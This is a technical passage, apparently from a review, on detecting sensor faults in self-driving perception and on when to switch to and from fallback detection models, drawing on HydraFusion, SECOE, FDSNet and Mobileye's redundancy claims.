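Suppose a radar also measures the car, at 30 metres with an uncertainty of 0.5. The disagreement is 0.4 between radar and camera, but 30 between radar and LiDAR. The LiDAR is probably the faulty sensor, because it conflicts with the other two and they agree with each other. This reasoning assumes that only one sensor has failed. Heavy snow could distort the camera and LiDAR readings together and make a correct radar look faulty. According to Possenti and colleagues, one existing method for diagnosing cameras and LiDAR treats the radar as a fault-free reference, which works only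 while the radar is healthy.

Earlier measurements can partly replace a third sensor. A car that was 30.5 metres ahead a tenth of a second ago cannot be 12 metres ahead now. Zhou and colleagues propose comparing each sensor's reading with a prediction from previous frames, but did not test the idea. It should work better for sudden faults than for gradual ones, because a slow drift would also distort the prediction.

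Results from healthy sensors often differ, which makes it hard to set any threshold for how much disagreement indicates a fault. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only and a LiDAR-only detector on nuScenes without adding any faults. Both detectors found 37.8% of the objects, the camera detector alone found 8.6%, the LiDAR detector alone found 22.4%, and neither found the remaining 31.2%. Of the objects found by at least one detector, 45% were found by only one. The pattern also depends on the type of object, with the camera detector alone finding 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks.

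One cone missing from the LiDAR's results is therefore weak evidence of a fault. Suddenly losing every distant vehicle that the radar still detected would be much stronger evidence. A cross-check has to compare the current disagreement with what is normal for the same kinds of object at the same distances. It also cannot detect a problem that affects both sensors in the same way, just as it would not flag the 31.2% of objects that neither detector found.

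### The model's own confidence

Aher tested whether sensor degradation could be detected from the confidence that YOLOv8 already gives each box. Average confidence followed accuracy closely, with a correlation of 0.90, but it gave no warning before accuracy had fallen by 20%. Three standard image-quality scores gave no early warning either. A measure of how far an image's features lay from those of clean images did give early warning, but its lead was 0.19 on the severity scale, compared with 0.47 for the trained monitor.

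A detector's confidence can stay high on bad input because it measures how strongly the features favour one answer, not how closely they resemble features seen in training. Suppose a detector computes its confidence that an object is a car as σ(2x − 4), where x is the strength of some visual pattern. In training, x was about 0.5 for background and 3.5 for cars, which gives confidences of 0.05 and 0.95. If a streak of lens flare produces an x of 8, the confidence rises to 0.99999, even though no training example had an x near 8. Training on clean images does not correct this, because they never produce such inputs.

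The average also leaves out missed objects. If fog hides eight of ten cars, the detector produces no boxes for them, and the two nearest cars may still score 0.9. Comparing several separately trained networks can expose some of these errors because their answers may differ on unfamiliar input, but networks trained on the same clean data can make the same mistake.

### Fog, glare, jamming and sensor loss

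The table lists the best recent result for each kind of failure. The tests differ too much to compare one row with another.

| Failure | Detector | Detection | False alarms | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense smoke, LiDAR | Autoencoder plus timer (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Both smoke runs | None in two clear-air runs | 52 s before data loss in one run |
| Fog, rain and snow, camera | Trained classifier (Aher) | 84.2% balanced accuracy on real images | Not reported | Simulated fog: 0.50 on the severity scale before a 20% accuracy loss |
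| Glare, camera | Trained classifier (Aher) | Warned in the simulated test | Not reported | No lead to measure, as YOLOv8 never lost 20% |
| Radar interference | Count of corrupted signals | Not reported | Not reported | One radar frame, 26 to 80 ms |
| Satellite-positioning jamming | Neural network (Kesić and colleagues) | 99.8 to 99.9% in the laboratory | 0 to 1.0% in the laboratory | Uses 10 s of data |
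| Sensor loss | Message timer | Any silence longer than the limit | Not reported | 1.0 to 1.5 s |

**Fog** lowers the contrast of camera images, especially for distant objects. A LiDAR loses echoes from objects in fog, but its total number of points may barely change because droplets close to the car create new ones. The spread of distances is therefore a better clue than the total. Some of the loss happens in the LiDAR's own processing, which normally reduces the light returning from each pulse to a few peaks. *Fog-FWL* (2026) finds that this step discards most returns from objects in dense fog.

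Neither fog result in the table establishes how well a car would detect fog. Mukherjee and colleagues tested smoke in tunnels. Aher's balanced accuracy, which weights each class equally, measures how well the classifier recognised fog, rain and snow, but not how often it would raise a false alarm on a clear day.

**Glare** in a camera image can be haze or rays from a direct light source, ghosts and streaks from reflections inside the lens, or overexposure, which turns bright areas white and erases their detail (*DeLux*, 2026). Counting saturated pixels would reveal overexposure but could miss a pale haze, so a trained classifier is the better choice. Aher's classifier needs only one image, which keeps the delay short, but a passing headlight could trigger it. Aher suggests using several frames to suppress such alarms.

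Glare can also affect LiDAR by producing false echoes. *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (2026) predicts how bright the glare should be at the position and time of each echo. An echo no brighter than that prediction is probably false.

**Radar interference** comes mostly from other cars. An automotive radar transmits chirps, which are short signals whose frequency rises steadily. *FMCW Radar Interference Mitigation based on the Fractional Fourier Transform* (2025) explains that another radar's chirp shows up in the output while the two signals' frequencies cross. Chirps with a different pattern from the radar's own raise the background noise, which can hide weak echoes, while chirps with a similar pattern can create ghost objects (Miccoli, Todisco and colleagues, *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies*, 2026).

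Miccoli and colleagues simulated two ways for a radar to detect interference on a crowded motorway. It can count corrupted chirps during a frame, or listen for other transmitters in the pause before the next frame. Their front radar sends 2,000 chirps per frame and starts a new frame every 25.6 milliseconds. They treat a frame as lost if 400 chirps are corrupted, and the radar as failed after three lost frames in a row, or about 77 milliseconds. They used the simulator's record of which chirps collide, so the study does not show how reliably a real radar would detect them. An alarm may not require switching to a fallback model, since the radar can first try another frequency.

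**Satellite-positioning jamming** weakens the signals from many satellites at once, and some drop out and return. Strong jamming leaves the receiver with no position, which is easy to notice. Moderate jamming is more dangerous because the receiver still reports a position as valid when it is metres off. The network from Kesić and colleagues checks ten seconds of the receiver's standard output for these patterns.

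The network's near-perfect laboratory results held up in the field only for strong jamming. It detected 97.7% of windows in which the signal had dropped by at least 10 decibels, 65.4% of those with drops of 6 to 10 decibels, and 23.2% of those with drops of 3 to 6, with no false alarms in 64 clean windows. A plain threshold on average signal strength did just as well on the strongest jamming, at 98.5%, but detected only 34.1% of the middle group and 12.9% of the weakest. Another network, which had matched the first in the laboratory, wrongly flagged 60.6% of the clean field windows.

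Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high when jamming is rare. Ten hours of driving contain 3,600 ten-second windows. If a jammer is active for one minute in that time, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 36 false alarms and at most 6 correct ones.

**Sensor loss** is the easiest failure to detect when messages stop, because a timer always detects the gap once its limit has passed. Empty scans and black images still arrive on time, but they can be detected within one frame by a point count or average brightness of zero. Frozen data are harder to detect, since each image looks normal and may even carry a new timestamp. One sign is that successive images are identical while the wheels are turning. Shortening the timer's limit speeds up detection, but if the limit is too close to the normal gap between messages, a brief delay in the car's internal network will be mistaken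 for a dead sensor.

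## Deciding when to switch and when to switch back

An alarm is evidence that a sensor has failed, but the decision to change models also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The car could switch too late and rely on a model that cannot handle the fault, or switch needlessly and lose accuracy while all its sensors are working.

### The break-even probability

Zhang and colleagues report that the MIT version of BEVFusion scores 66.9 mAP with all sensors and 0.0 without LiDAR, because even its camera branch needs LiDAR data. In their results, a camera-only detector scores 32.6 whether or not the LiDAR works. If the LiDAR has failed with probability p, the fused model's expected score is 66.9 × (1 − p). This equals 32.6 when p is about 0.51, so switching to the camera-only detector gives a higher expected score once the probability of LiDAR failure exceeds about 51%.

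The same reasoning covers other faults. If a needless switch costs L points and a justified switch gains G points, switching pays when:

p > L / (L + G)

When the LiDAR appears to have failed, switching to the fallback gains 32.6 points if it has failed and loses 34.3 if it hasn't, so switching raises the expected score only when the probability of failure is above about 51%. If all six cameras fail, the obvious fallback is the LiDAR-only CenterPoint, which scores 56.3. BEVFusion still scores 56.2 without its cameras, so a justified switch gains only 0.1 points, while a needless one loses 10.6. Switching is therefore worthwhile only when the probability of camera failure is above about 99%.

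| Fault | BEVFusion with the fault | Fallback | Switch if the chance of this fault exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All LiDAR data lost | 0.0 | 32.6 | 51% |
| LiDAR covers only the 120 degrees ahead | 20.2 | 32.6 | 73% |
| LiDAR reduced to 4 beams | 41.2 | 32.6 | Never |
| All six cameras lost | 56.2 | 56.3 | 99% |

Even with only four working LiDAR beams, BEVFusion does better than the camera-only detector. The switching decision therefore has to depend on how severe a fault is as well as how likely it is. It also has to depend on the fused model. Grace-BEV scores 32.8 without LiDAR, so replacing it with the camera-only detector would gain nothing even if the LiDAR had certainly failed.

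### Why mAP is an imperfect measure of harm

These thresholds weight every point of mAP equally, but some detection errors have much worse consequences than others. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) scores a phantom object by the speed the car loses by braking for it, and a missed object by how hard the car would later need to brake. On nuScenes and another driving dataset, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error.

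Some dangerous errors hardly affect mAP. In *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025), late detections and wrong headings lowered a driving planner's score while mAP stayed at 100. Two sets of position errors on nearby objects gave almost the same mAP, 83.2 and 83.3. The planner's score rose with the first set but fell with the second, which placed the objects farther away than they were. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) gives a related example, a box that doesn't cover the side of an obstacle that faces the car.

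*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that mAP correlates strongly with results in closed-loop tests, where a planner acts on the detections, but that NDS predicts those results better. The tests used only one planner, and other planners might depend on different details.

Using NDS instead of mAP lowers the threshold for LiDAR loss from 51% to 45% and the one for camera loss from 99% to 77%. BEVFusion's NDS is 69.7 with all sensors, 0.0 without LiDAR and 61.5 without cameras. The camera-only detector scores 38.2 and CenterPoint scores 63.4. The 99% threshold was not very reliable because it depended on a difference of 0.1 mAP between two models.

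A designer can also weight the two mistakes by how harmful they are. If a point lost during a real LiDAR failure is five times as harmful as a point lost through a needless switch, the mAP threshold for LiDAR loss becomes 34.3 / (34.3 + 5 × 32.6), or 17%. The weight can matter more than the exact accuracy of either model.

### How many alarms are enough

Suppose the LiDAR is faulty in 1 frame per 1,000, and a detector flags 99% of faulty frames and 1% of healthy ones. Out of 100,000 frames, 100 are faulty and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 healthy frames. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, so the chance of a fault after a single alarm is 9%, below even the 17% threshold.

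A second alarm in the next frame makes a fault much more likely. If errors in successive frames are independent and a real fault lasts through all of them, each alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by 99. The probability rises to about 91% after two alarms and 99.9% after three. Two alarms are then enough to switch for a LiDAR loss, while the cameras need three to pass their 99% threshold.

Waiting the first few frames for confirmation adds little delay and makes false switches much rarer. At 20 frames a second and 30 metres per second, the car travels 1.5 metres per frame, so it travels 3 metres further if the system waits two extra frames before switching. A system that switches after one alarm would switch needlessly about every 5 seconds. Requiring two alarms would reduce this to about once every 8 minutes, and requiring three would reduce it to about once every 14 hours.

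These figures are too optimistic, because errors in successive frames often have the same cause. Low sun or an unusually open road can cause false alarms for several seconds. Suppose a false alarm has an 80% chance of repeating in the next frame. The second and third alarms then multiply the odds of a fault by only 0.99/0.8, or about 1.24 each. After three alarms in a row, the chance of a fault is 13% instead of 99.9%.

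A 1% false-alarm rate may be unrealistically low. *TRIM* (2026), which monitors a 3D detector through its internal activations, has a false-alarm rate of 64.2% when set to catch 90% of failures. Each alarm therefore multiplies the odds of a failure by only 1.4. If the initial probability of failure is 1 in 1,000, it would take 21 independent alarms in a row to raise it above 51%. At a detection rate of 95%, using eight frames instead of one reduced the false-alarm rate only from 82.6% to 77.4%. Recognising a detector's mistakes is harder than recognising a dead LiDAR, so these results apply more to subtle degradation than to sensor loss.

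When errors persist, a different kind of evidence is more useful than another frame of the same kind. A low point count followed by a disagreement with the radar supports a switch better than two low point counts, provided that the two checks don't fail for the same reasons. Extra evidence also helped a different kind of driving monitor, described in *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), which flags a planned path that contradicts the driving model's own written explanation. Giving the monitor the path's position relative to the lanes, in addition to its raw coordinates, raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82 across four versions, though false alarms remained common.

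### Separate thresholds for leaving and returning

If a system switches models at a single threshold, such as a 51% probability of a fault, it will keep switching back and forth when its estimate hovers around that threshold. Engineers call this chattering or flapping. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using one threshold for leaving the full model and a lower one for returning to it. Between the two, the system keeps whichever model is running. *Predictive Bayesian Arbitration* (2026), a paper on switching network services to backup computers, places the thresholds at equal distances above and below a central value that depends on the costs of switching unnecessarily and of failing to switch when needed.

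If the estimated probability of LiDAR loss runs through 60, 75, 55, 48, 62, 40 and 28%, a single threshold at 51% would cause four switches. Hysteresis with thresholds of 71% and 31% would cause two, to the fallback at 75% and back to the full model at 28%. However, hysteresis sometimes keeps the system on the worse model. At 40%, the car is still using the fallback, which has an expected score of 32.6 mAP, compared with 40.1 for the full model.

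*LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two-threshold rule in a system that warns of situations such as an approaching emergency vehicle. The system's raw score can fluctuate near the decision boundary, as a sensor-health score might, and the two thresholds stop small fluctuations from turning the warning on and off.

Researchers have paid less attention to when a system should switch back than to when it should switch away. The Simplex architecture, an established design for safe control, pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one. In the traditional form, the simpler controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a rule for switching back, which requires more than the end of the condition that triggered the switch. The high-performance controller regains control only if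 a simulation predicts no new switch in the near future, or if the machine's state is far enough from the switching boundary.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested widely separated switching thresholds on a motorised pendulum that has to balance upright. They calculated an instability index from the pendulum's angles and speeds. The system left the neural controller when the index reached 1 and returned to it only when the index dropped below 0.1. They derived the upper threshold from the pendulum's equations of motion and chose the lower one by experiment. No comparable equations describe how fog affects a LiDAR, so designers of perception systems would have to tune both thresholds on recorded data.

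Phan and colleagues also keep the neural controller running in "shadow mode", where it calculates commands that the machine does not carry out. A perception system could likewise keep its full model running and compare its detections with the fallback's before switching back, but it would have to run both models at once.

Some designs let a person decide when to switch back after a serious event. After an emergency stop, Nesti's small rover waits for an operator's acknowledgement before its neural controller can drive again. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule after a remote operator has taken over a car. The car can also switch automatically from neural networks to a simpler program that groups LiDAR points by shape and size. This program is a fallback for objects the networks have not encountered before, but it needs LiDAR data, so it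 could not help if the LiDAR failed.

### Minimum dwell times

A minimum dwell time forces the system to keep a model for a set period after each switch. According to the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), a short dwell time permits frequent switching, which can make a control system unstable, while a long one makes the system slow to respond. Designers can combine a dwell time with hysteresis.

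*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that hysteresis alone can guarantee a minimum time between switches for a class of control systems. Intuitively, the score needs time to cross the gap between the two switching thresholds. If the fault probability can change by at most 5 percentage points per frame, a gap of 40 points keeps switches at least eight frames apart. But in the alarm example, one extra alarm raised the probability from 9% to 91%, enough to jump the whole gap. A system that reacts this sharply also needs an explicit dwell time.

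The dwell time should delay switching back to the full model more than switching away from it. Suppose a car has just gone back to BEVFusion and its LiDAR then fails completely. If a two-second dwell applied in both directions, the car would travel 60 metres at motorway speed using BEVFusion, which scores 0.0 without LiDAR. If the dwell applied only to the fallback, the car could switch immediately, and a false alarm would at worst leave it for two seconds on a model that scores 32.6.

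*RAMS* (2026) measured how much waiting for consistent readings delays switching in a system that changes to smaller models when its processor is overloaded. Requiring up to five consistent readings did not change how often each model ran. When the system required ten, 7% of runs under heavy load still used a larger model than intended. The right number for a sensor fault will depend on how quickly the fault develops.

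### What happens to object tracks

A car acts on the output of a tracker, which links detections across frames, estimates each object's speed and predicts where it will be next. Switching models disturbs this process even if both models work well, because they make different errors.

Suppose the full model places a car ahead at 40.0 metres and the fallback places it at 40.7 metres in the next frame. At 20 frames a second, a tracker that treated the difference as real motion would calculate a change in relative speed of 14 metres per second. The tracker needs a signal that the model has changed so that it can give the new positions less weight. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends increasing the assumed uncertainty of a missing sensor, adjusting how much evidence a new track requires, and retuning how long a track survives without detections.

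That last setting matters because the fallback will miss some objects that the full model detected. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) describe a car that a LiDAR detector misses for three frames. A standard tracker treats the misses as independent, each with a 5% chance, and lowers the probability that the car exists from 0.999 to 0.11. If the tracker allows for persistent misses, the probability is still 0.875. Without that allowance, the tracker could delete real vehicles after a switch to the fallback.

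A tracker can also confuse objects' identities when cameras fail. *ModTrack* (2026) tested a tracker with every possible subset of seven cameras. The standard deviation of its identity score across subsets was 2.9 points with six cameras and 15.7 with three, so with three the score depended heavily on which cameras remained. If a tracker gives a new identity to an object it was already following, it loses the motion history that the planner uses to predict the object's path.

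### Attackers who exploit the switch

An attacker can make a healthy sensor look faulty so that the car switches to a weaker model. In the BEVFusion example, this lowers mAP from 66.9 to 32.6 even though every sensor is intact. An attacker can also make a faulty sensor look healthy, so that its data continue to corrupt the full model's output. Lowering the switching threshold makes the first attack easier and the second harder.

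Requiring repeated alarms offers little protection against an attacker, because the 1% false-alarm rate describes ordinary driving, and an attacker who can cause one false alarm may be able to cause several in succession. A long dwell time can make an attack more harmful, since a brief disturbance then keeps the car on the fallback for the whole period. A fallback that loses little accuracy limits the damage from a forced switch.

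Zhou and colleagues point out that a sensor under attack can report high confidence in a wrong measurement. A selector that detects a conflict between two sensors could therefore drop the healthy one.

Their 2026 study measured how attacks on one sensor affect camera-radar fusion. They altered nuScenes data with eight kinds of camera disturbance and three kinds of radar disturbance. They then tested two object detectors, RADIANT and CRN, and three models that estimate depth. They report four findings:

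- Camera attacks harmed both tasks, and stronger attacks did more harm. The strongest Gaussian blur lowered mAP from 47.3 to 35.3 for CRN and from 36.3 to 27.2 for RADIANT. One depth model's average error grew fivefold.
- Moderate attacks were enough for severe damage. A medium level of the same blur had already lowered CRN to 36.2.
- Radar attacks affected depth estimation much less than camera attacks did. When the radar's depth errors reached 200%, the error of that same depth model rose by only 13%.
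- Radar attacks hardly affected object detection. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered CRN from 57.5 to 55.9 and RADIANT from 38.0 to 37.0.

CRN's score without an attack differs between the camera and radar tests, so only the size of each drop is comparable. The attack strengths are not equivalent, and the study did not attack both sensors together, so its results do not show that radar is more trustworthy. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the models, which rely on dense camera features and discard radar points that don't match an object already proposed from the image. This filter protects against false radar data when the camera is right, but when the camera is wrong, it could discard the correct radar data that a fallback would need.

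For severe attacks, they propose "gated failover". The system would have a camera-only path, a mostly radar path and a fused path. A reliability module would give each path a weight, with the three weights adding up to 1, based on each sensor's uncertainty and the agreement between them. It could then blend the paths or select one. To train the module, they suggest using the error (loss) of each path on examples with known answers:

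target weight of path k = exp(−Lₖ/τ) / Σ exp(−Lⱼ/τ)

Here Lₖ is the loss of path k, the sum runs over all three paths, and a smaller τ gives more weight to the path with the lowest loss. If τ is 0.5 and the losses are 2.0 for the camera path, 0.5 for the radar path and 1.0 for the fused path, the target weights are 0.035, 0.705 and 0.260 respectively.

Zhou and colleagues did not build or test this design, so there is no evidence yet that it would resist an attacker who tries to force a switch. They ask future studies to include moderate attacks and disturbances absent from training, and to report whether the system picks the right sensor to rely on less.

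## Choosing from a set of separate models

The most direct way to prepare for sensor failures is to train a separate model for each useful set of sensors and have a selector choose among them. A car might carry one model that uses its cameras, LiDAR and radar, another that uses only cameras and radar, and a third that uses only radar. If the LiDAR fails, the selector picks a model that doesn't use it, so the bad data cannot affect the detections.

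### Counting and pruning the models

Each sensor either works or doesn't, so n sensors have 2ⁿ combinations. Each combination except the one where nothing works could have its own model, which makes 2ⁿ − 1 possible models. Three sensors give 7 (for three single sensors, three pairs and the full set), and five give 31. The nuScenes car, with six cameras, five radars and a LiDAR, could have 4,095.

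Designers can shorten this list by treating all sensors of one kind as a single unit. This reduces the nuScenes car to three units and seven models, but then no model matches the loss of one camera out of six. They can also leave out a model if another performs nearly as well in its place. For example, BEVFusion without its cameras performs almost as well as a dedicated LiDAR-only detector, so that detector would add almost nothing if losing all the cameras were the only fault to plan for.

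The shortest list of models that covers every combination of working sensors has one model per sensor, because any surviving sensor then has a model that can use it. Models that combine several sensors improve accuracy but are not needed for coverage.

### HydraFusion step by step

HydraFusion, from 2022, is an early version of this design, and later papers build on it or use it for comparison. Its test car has two cameras, a LiDAR and a radar, which can be combined in 15 ways. Malawade and colleagues expected that training a model for each combination would make the system much larger and slower to train without making it noticeably more accurate. They kept seven models, which they call branches: one for each sensor, one for the two cameras together, one for LiDAR and radar, and one for both cameras and the LiDAR. Four of the seven don't use the LiDAR, so they can still run if it fails.

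Their notation describes the selection in three steps:

Ω = π(X), φ* = ρ(Ω), Y = φ*(X)

X is the data from all sensors. The function π works out the driving context Ω, such as snow or a city street. The function ρ chooses the branches φ* that suit this context, and these produce the detections Y. In practice, the system processes each input as follows:

1. A small network called a stem turns each sensor's data into features. Each kind of sensor has its own stem, and the two cameras share one. The branches are therefore not completely separate models, since they have their first layers in common.
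2. The selector, or gate, ranks the seven branches by how well it expects them to do on this input.
3. The best k branches run, each using only the features of its own sensors. In most of the tests k is 3.
4. A fusion block merges their boxes, after converting the radar and LiDAR boxes from a top-down view to the camera's view.

Malawade and colleagues tried three rules for the last step. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the most confident of several overlapping boxes and deletes the rest. Soft-NMS lowers the confidence of the others instead of deleting them. Weighted box fusion averages the boxes' coordinates, giving confident boxes more weight. If one branch puts the left edge of a car at pixel 100 with confidence 0.9 and another puts it at pixel 120 with confidence 0.3, the merged edge is at (0.9 × 100 + 0.3 × 120) / 1.2, or pixel 105.

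The gate comes in rule-based and learned versions. The rule-based gate takes the context from outside sources, such as a weather service, a clock and a map, and looks up a fixed ranking of the branches. The ranking draws partly on this assessment of each sensor, which Malawade and colleagues made by looking at example scenes:

| Scene | Camera | LiDAR | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Good | Poor | Poor |
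| Rain | Poor | Good | Good |
| Fog | Poor | Good | Good |
| Snow | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Night | Poor | Good | Good |

The learned gate, which needs no list of contexts, is a small network that reads the features from all the stems and predicts each branch's loss, the error measure used in training. Malawade and colleagues trained it after the branches were finished, using the losses those branches had produced. A second version adds an attention layer, which lets the gate focus on the most informative parts of the features. For comparison, they ranked the branches by their true losses, which a car cannot calculate on the road.

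### What the 13.66% and 14.54% gains measure

The tests used RADIATE, a dataset of real driving that includes fog, rain, snow and night scenes. The scores are mAP for 2D boxes in the camera image at an IoU threshold of 0.5, so they can't be compared with nuScenes scores.

HydraFusion's best version scored 81.31 mAP, while three early-fusion models averaged 67.65 and five late-fusion models averaged 66.77. The published gains of 13.66% over early fusion and 14.54% over late fusion are the differences between these scores, so they are points of mAP rather than percentages. They also compare HydraFusion's best version with the averages of the other designs. HydraFusion's best version scored about 10 points higher than the best early-fusion model (71.63) and the best late-fusion model (71.16).

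The result also depends heavily on how the system merges the boxes. The first three columns of scores are for three branches, and the last is the best result with only one:

| Gate | Weighted box fusion | NMS | Soft-NMS | One branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 75.6 | 76.4 | 68.8 | 77.6 |
| Learned | 75.2 | 78.1 | 77.4 | 67.6 |
| Learned, with attention | 74.5 | 78.5 | 81.3 | 67.9 |
| True losses | 74.6 | 77.1 | 81.6 | 75.6 |

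The rule-based gate does slightly better than both learned gates with weighted box fusion, but much worse with soft-NMS. In the one-branch column, which is the closest to hard switching, the learned gates score below a model that always uses radar alone (69.4). The rule-based gate does well there, even beating a choice based on true losses, because the branch with the lowest loss does not always have the highest mAP. Malawade and colleagues still advise against running a single branch on a real car, because it would be too vulnerable to a blocked or broken sensor.

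There are two more reasons for caution. The paper gives two different scores for running all seven branches and merging them with NMS, 63.6 and 75.8. If the higher score is correct, choosing three branches adds only about 5.5 points to the best result from running all seven. The test set also seems to have had only 151 frames, because every published figure for how often a gate chose a branch is a multiple of 1/151. Differences of a few points may therefore be due to chance.

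The follow-up paper, *EcoFusion* (Malawade, Mortlock and Al Faruque, 2022), used the same dataset and found a smaller advantage. Late fusion of all four sensors scored 78.0, rather than the earlier 71.2, and early fusion of cameras and LiDAR scored 80.3. EcoFusion, which predicts the loss of whole combinations of branches and can also take their energy use into account, scored 84.3, about 4 points more than early fusion and 6 more than late fusion.

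HydraFusion's only results by weather are the qualitative ratings above, but Malawade and colleagues measured EcoFusion's average loss in eight kinds of scene. Early fusion did badly in fog and snow. By selecting branches, EcoFusion achieved up to 85.6% lower loss than early fusion in difficult conditions. Ordinary late fusion did well in all eight kinds of scene, with about the same loss as EcoFusion.

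Neither paper tested the loss of a sensor. A dead LiDAR could cause the learned gate to make poor choices, since the gate uses features from every stem and its training did not deliberately include dead sensors.

### Choosing the model with the fewest failed sensors

If the system already knows which sensors have failed, it can choose a model by counting the failed sensors among each model's inputs. AlShehri and Ramaswamy (2022), in *SECOE*, apply this idea to networks of many small sensors, such as those in factories. They train a base model on all the sensors and several sub-models, each on about half of them. When sensors fail, the system uses the sub-model with the fewest failed inputs. If two sub-models tie, it uses the one with the higher training accuracy, and if more than two tie, it takes a vote among them. The system replaces any value still missing with that sensor's average in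 the training data.

To keep the number of sub-models small, AlShehri and Ramaswamy group sensors whose readings rise and fall together. Each sub-model receives half of every group, so it usually has a related sensor to stand in for one it lacks. Suppose that six sensors form one group. The method takes sensors 1 to 3 for the first sub-model and moves along by one for each of the next, which gives four sub-models instead of 63:

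| Failed sensors | Model A (1, 2, 3) | Model B (2, 3, 4) | Model C (3, 4, 5) | Model D (4, 5, 6) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 failed | 0 | 0 | 0 | B, C and D vote |
| 3 | 1 failed | 1 failed | 1 failed | 0 | D |
| 1 and 2 | 2 failed | 1 failed | 0 | 0 | C or D, whichever trained better |
| 3 and 4 | 1 failed | 2 failed | 2 failed | 1 failed | A or D, with one value filled in |

If any one sensor fails, at least one of the four sub-models is unaffected, but some pairs of failures affect all four. The effect can therefore depend more on which sensors fail than on how many fail.

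Only one of the three datasets in the tests contains real sensor readings. It comes from a robot that follows a wall using 24 ultrasound sensors, and the model has to choose one of four movements. The other two use measurements of dried beans and steel plates in place of sensor readings.

AlShehri and Ramaswamy first chose the failures so that at least one sub-model was always unaffected. With half of the robot's sensors gone, SECOE chose the right movement 85.0% of the time. This was a relative gain of 94.42% over the base model, so the base model's accuracy was about 44%. The relative gains on the beans and steel plates were 77.49% and 61.64%.

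Random failures are a harder test because they may affect every sub-model. When 60% of the robot's sensors failed at random, the base model reached 51.8%, and SECOE was only 5 to 10 points better, depending on how one reads the paper's percentage. On the other two datasets, the base model did about as well as SECOE until roughly 30% of the sensors had failed.

SECOE works best when sensors can replace one another, as neighbouring ultrasound sensors often can. A camera and a radar are much less interchangeable. SECOE also can't detect fog or a dirty lens itself, so it depends on a separate detector to identify failed sensors.

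### Choosing how to fuse instead of which sensors to use

In *FDSNet*, Mohammed, Ibrahim and Omar (2025) keep all the sensors in use and choose between intermediate and late fusion. They reason that intermediate fusion works well when the sensors agree, while late fusion keeps conflicts from spreading through shared features.

FDSNet places the features from each sensor on a bird's-eye-view grid and calculates a disagreement score for every cell:

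score(x, y) = (1/M) Σ ‖fₘ(x, y) − μ(x, y)‖²

Here fₘ is the list of features from sensor m, μ is the average of these lists over all M sensors, and the score is the average squared distance of fₘ from μ. If two sensors have a single feature each, with values 1.0 and 0.8, the average is 0.9 and the score is 0.01. With values 2.0 and 0, the score is 1.0. FDSNet then averages the scores over the whole grid. If the result is below 0.5, FDSNet averages the sensors' features and runs one detector. Otherwise it detects objects from each sensor separately and combines the detections in proportion to their confidence.

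Averaging over the grid prevents small local conflicts from triggering a switch, but it can also hide a serious one. Suppose mud covers one of six cameras, raising the score to 2.0 in a sixth of the grid and leaving it at 0.1 elsewhere. The average is about 0.42, so FDSNet would continue with intermediate fusion. The score also doesn't identify which sensor is wrong, so after a switch, late fusion has to rely on each detector's confidence, which may stay high on bad data.

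On nuScenes with cameras, LiDAR and radar, Mohammed and colleagues report 73.2 mAP for intermediate fusion alone, 74.3 for late fusion alone and 75.9 for switching between them. They chose the threshold of 0.5 using the same validation data, which may slightly favour switching. They did not test sensor failures.

Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The mAP and average errors listed for the switching version give an NDS of 75.8, but the paper reports 78.1. The ten class scores for its camera-radar version average 60.3, but the stated mAP is 47.9. With discrepancies this large, a gain of 1.6 points over late fusion is weak evidence that switching helps.

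### Mobileye's two subsystems

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, reduces the set to two subsystems. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, one uses only cameras and the other uses only radar and LiDAR. Each builds its own model of everything the car needs to know about in its surroundings. Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* describes how the company ran a separate fleet of development cars for each subsystem to check that each could drive without the other. In the combined car, the camera subsystem is the main one and the radar-LiDAR subsystem is the backup.

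Mobileye argues that the chance of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' chances of missing it. If each fails in one hour out of 10,000 and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. The company concludes that it can validate each subsystem with tens of thousands of hours of data, and estimates that a system that fuses sensors earlier would need hundreds of millions.

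This calculation depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If just 1% of one subsystem's failures coincide with a failure of the other, both fail together once in a million hours, 100 times as often as if their failures were independent. The nuScenes results from Cao and colleagues show that using different sensors does not guarantee independent errors, so some overlap seems likely. Their camera detector missed 53.6% of objects and their LiDAR detector missed 39.8%. Both missed 31.2%, compared with the 21.3% expected if the misses were independent. Many of the objects both missed were probably small, distant or hidden, which makes them hard for any sensor to detect. These were research detectors without radar, and most of the missed objects would not have caused a crash, so the results are weak evidence of how often Mobileye's subsystems fail together.

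Two subsystems also need a rule for what to do when they disagree. Mobileye's *Driving AI* points out that a majority vote doesn't work if three systems give three different answers, such as turning left, turning right and going straight. The company's alternative uses a primary system, a fallback and a "guardian" that checks the primary's answer. If the guardian accepts the answer, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the fallback's answer without checking it.

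Mobileye states that if each of the three fails independently with a probability of at most ε, the combined error is of order ε². The reason is that a wrong result requires at least two failures:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its answer.
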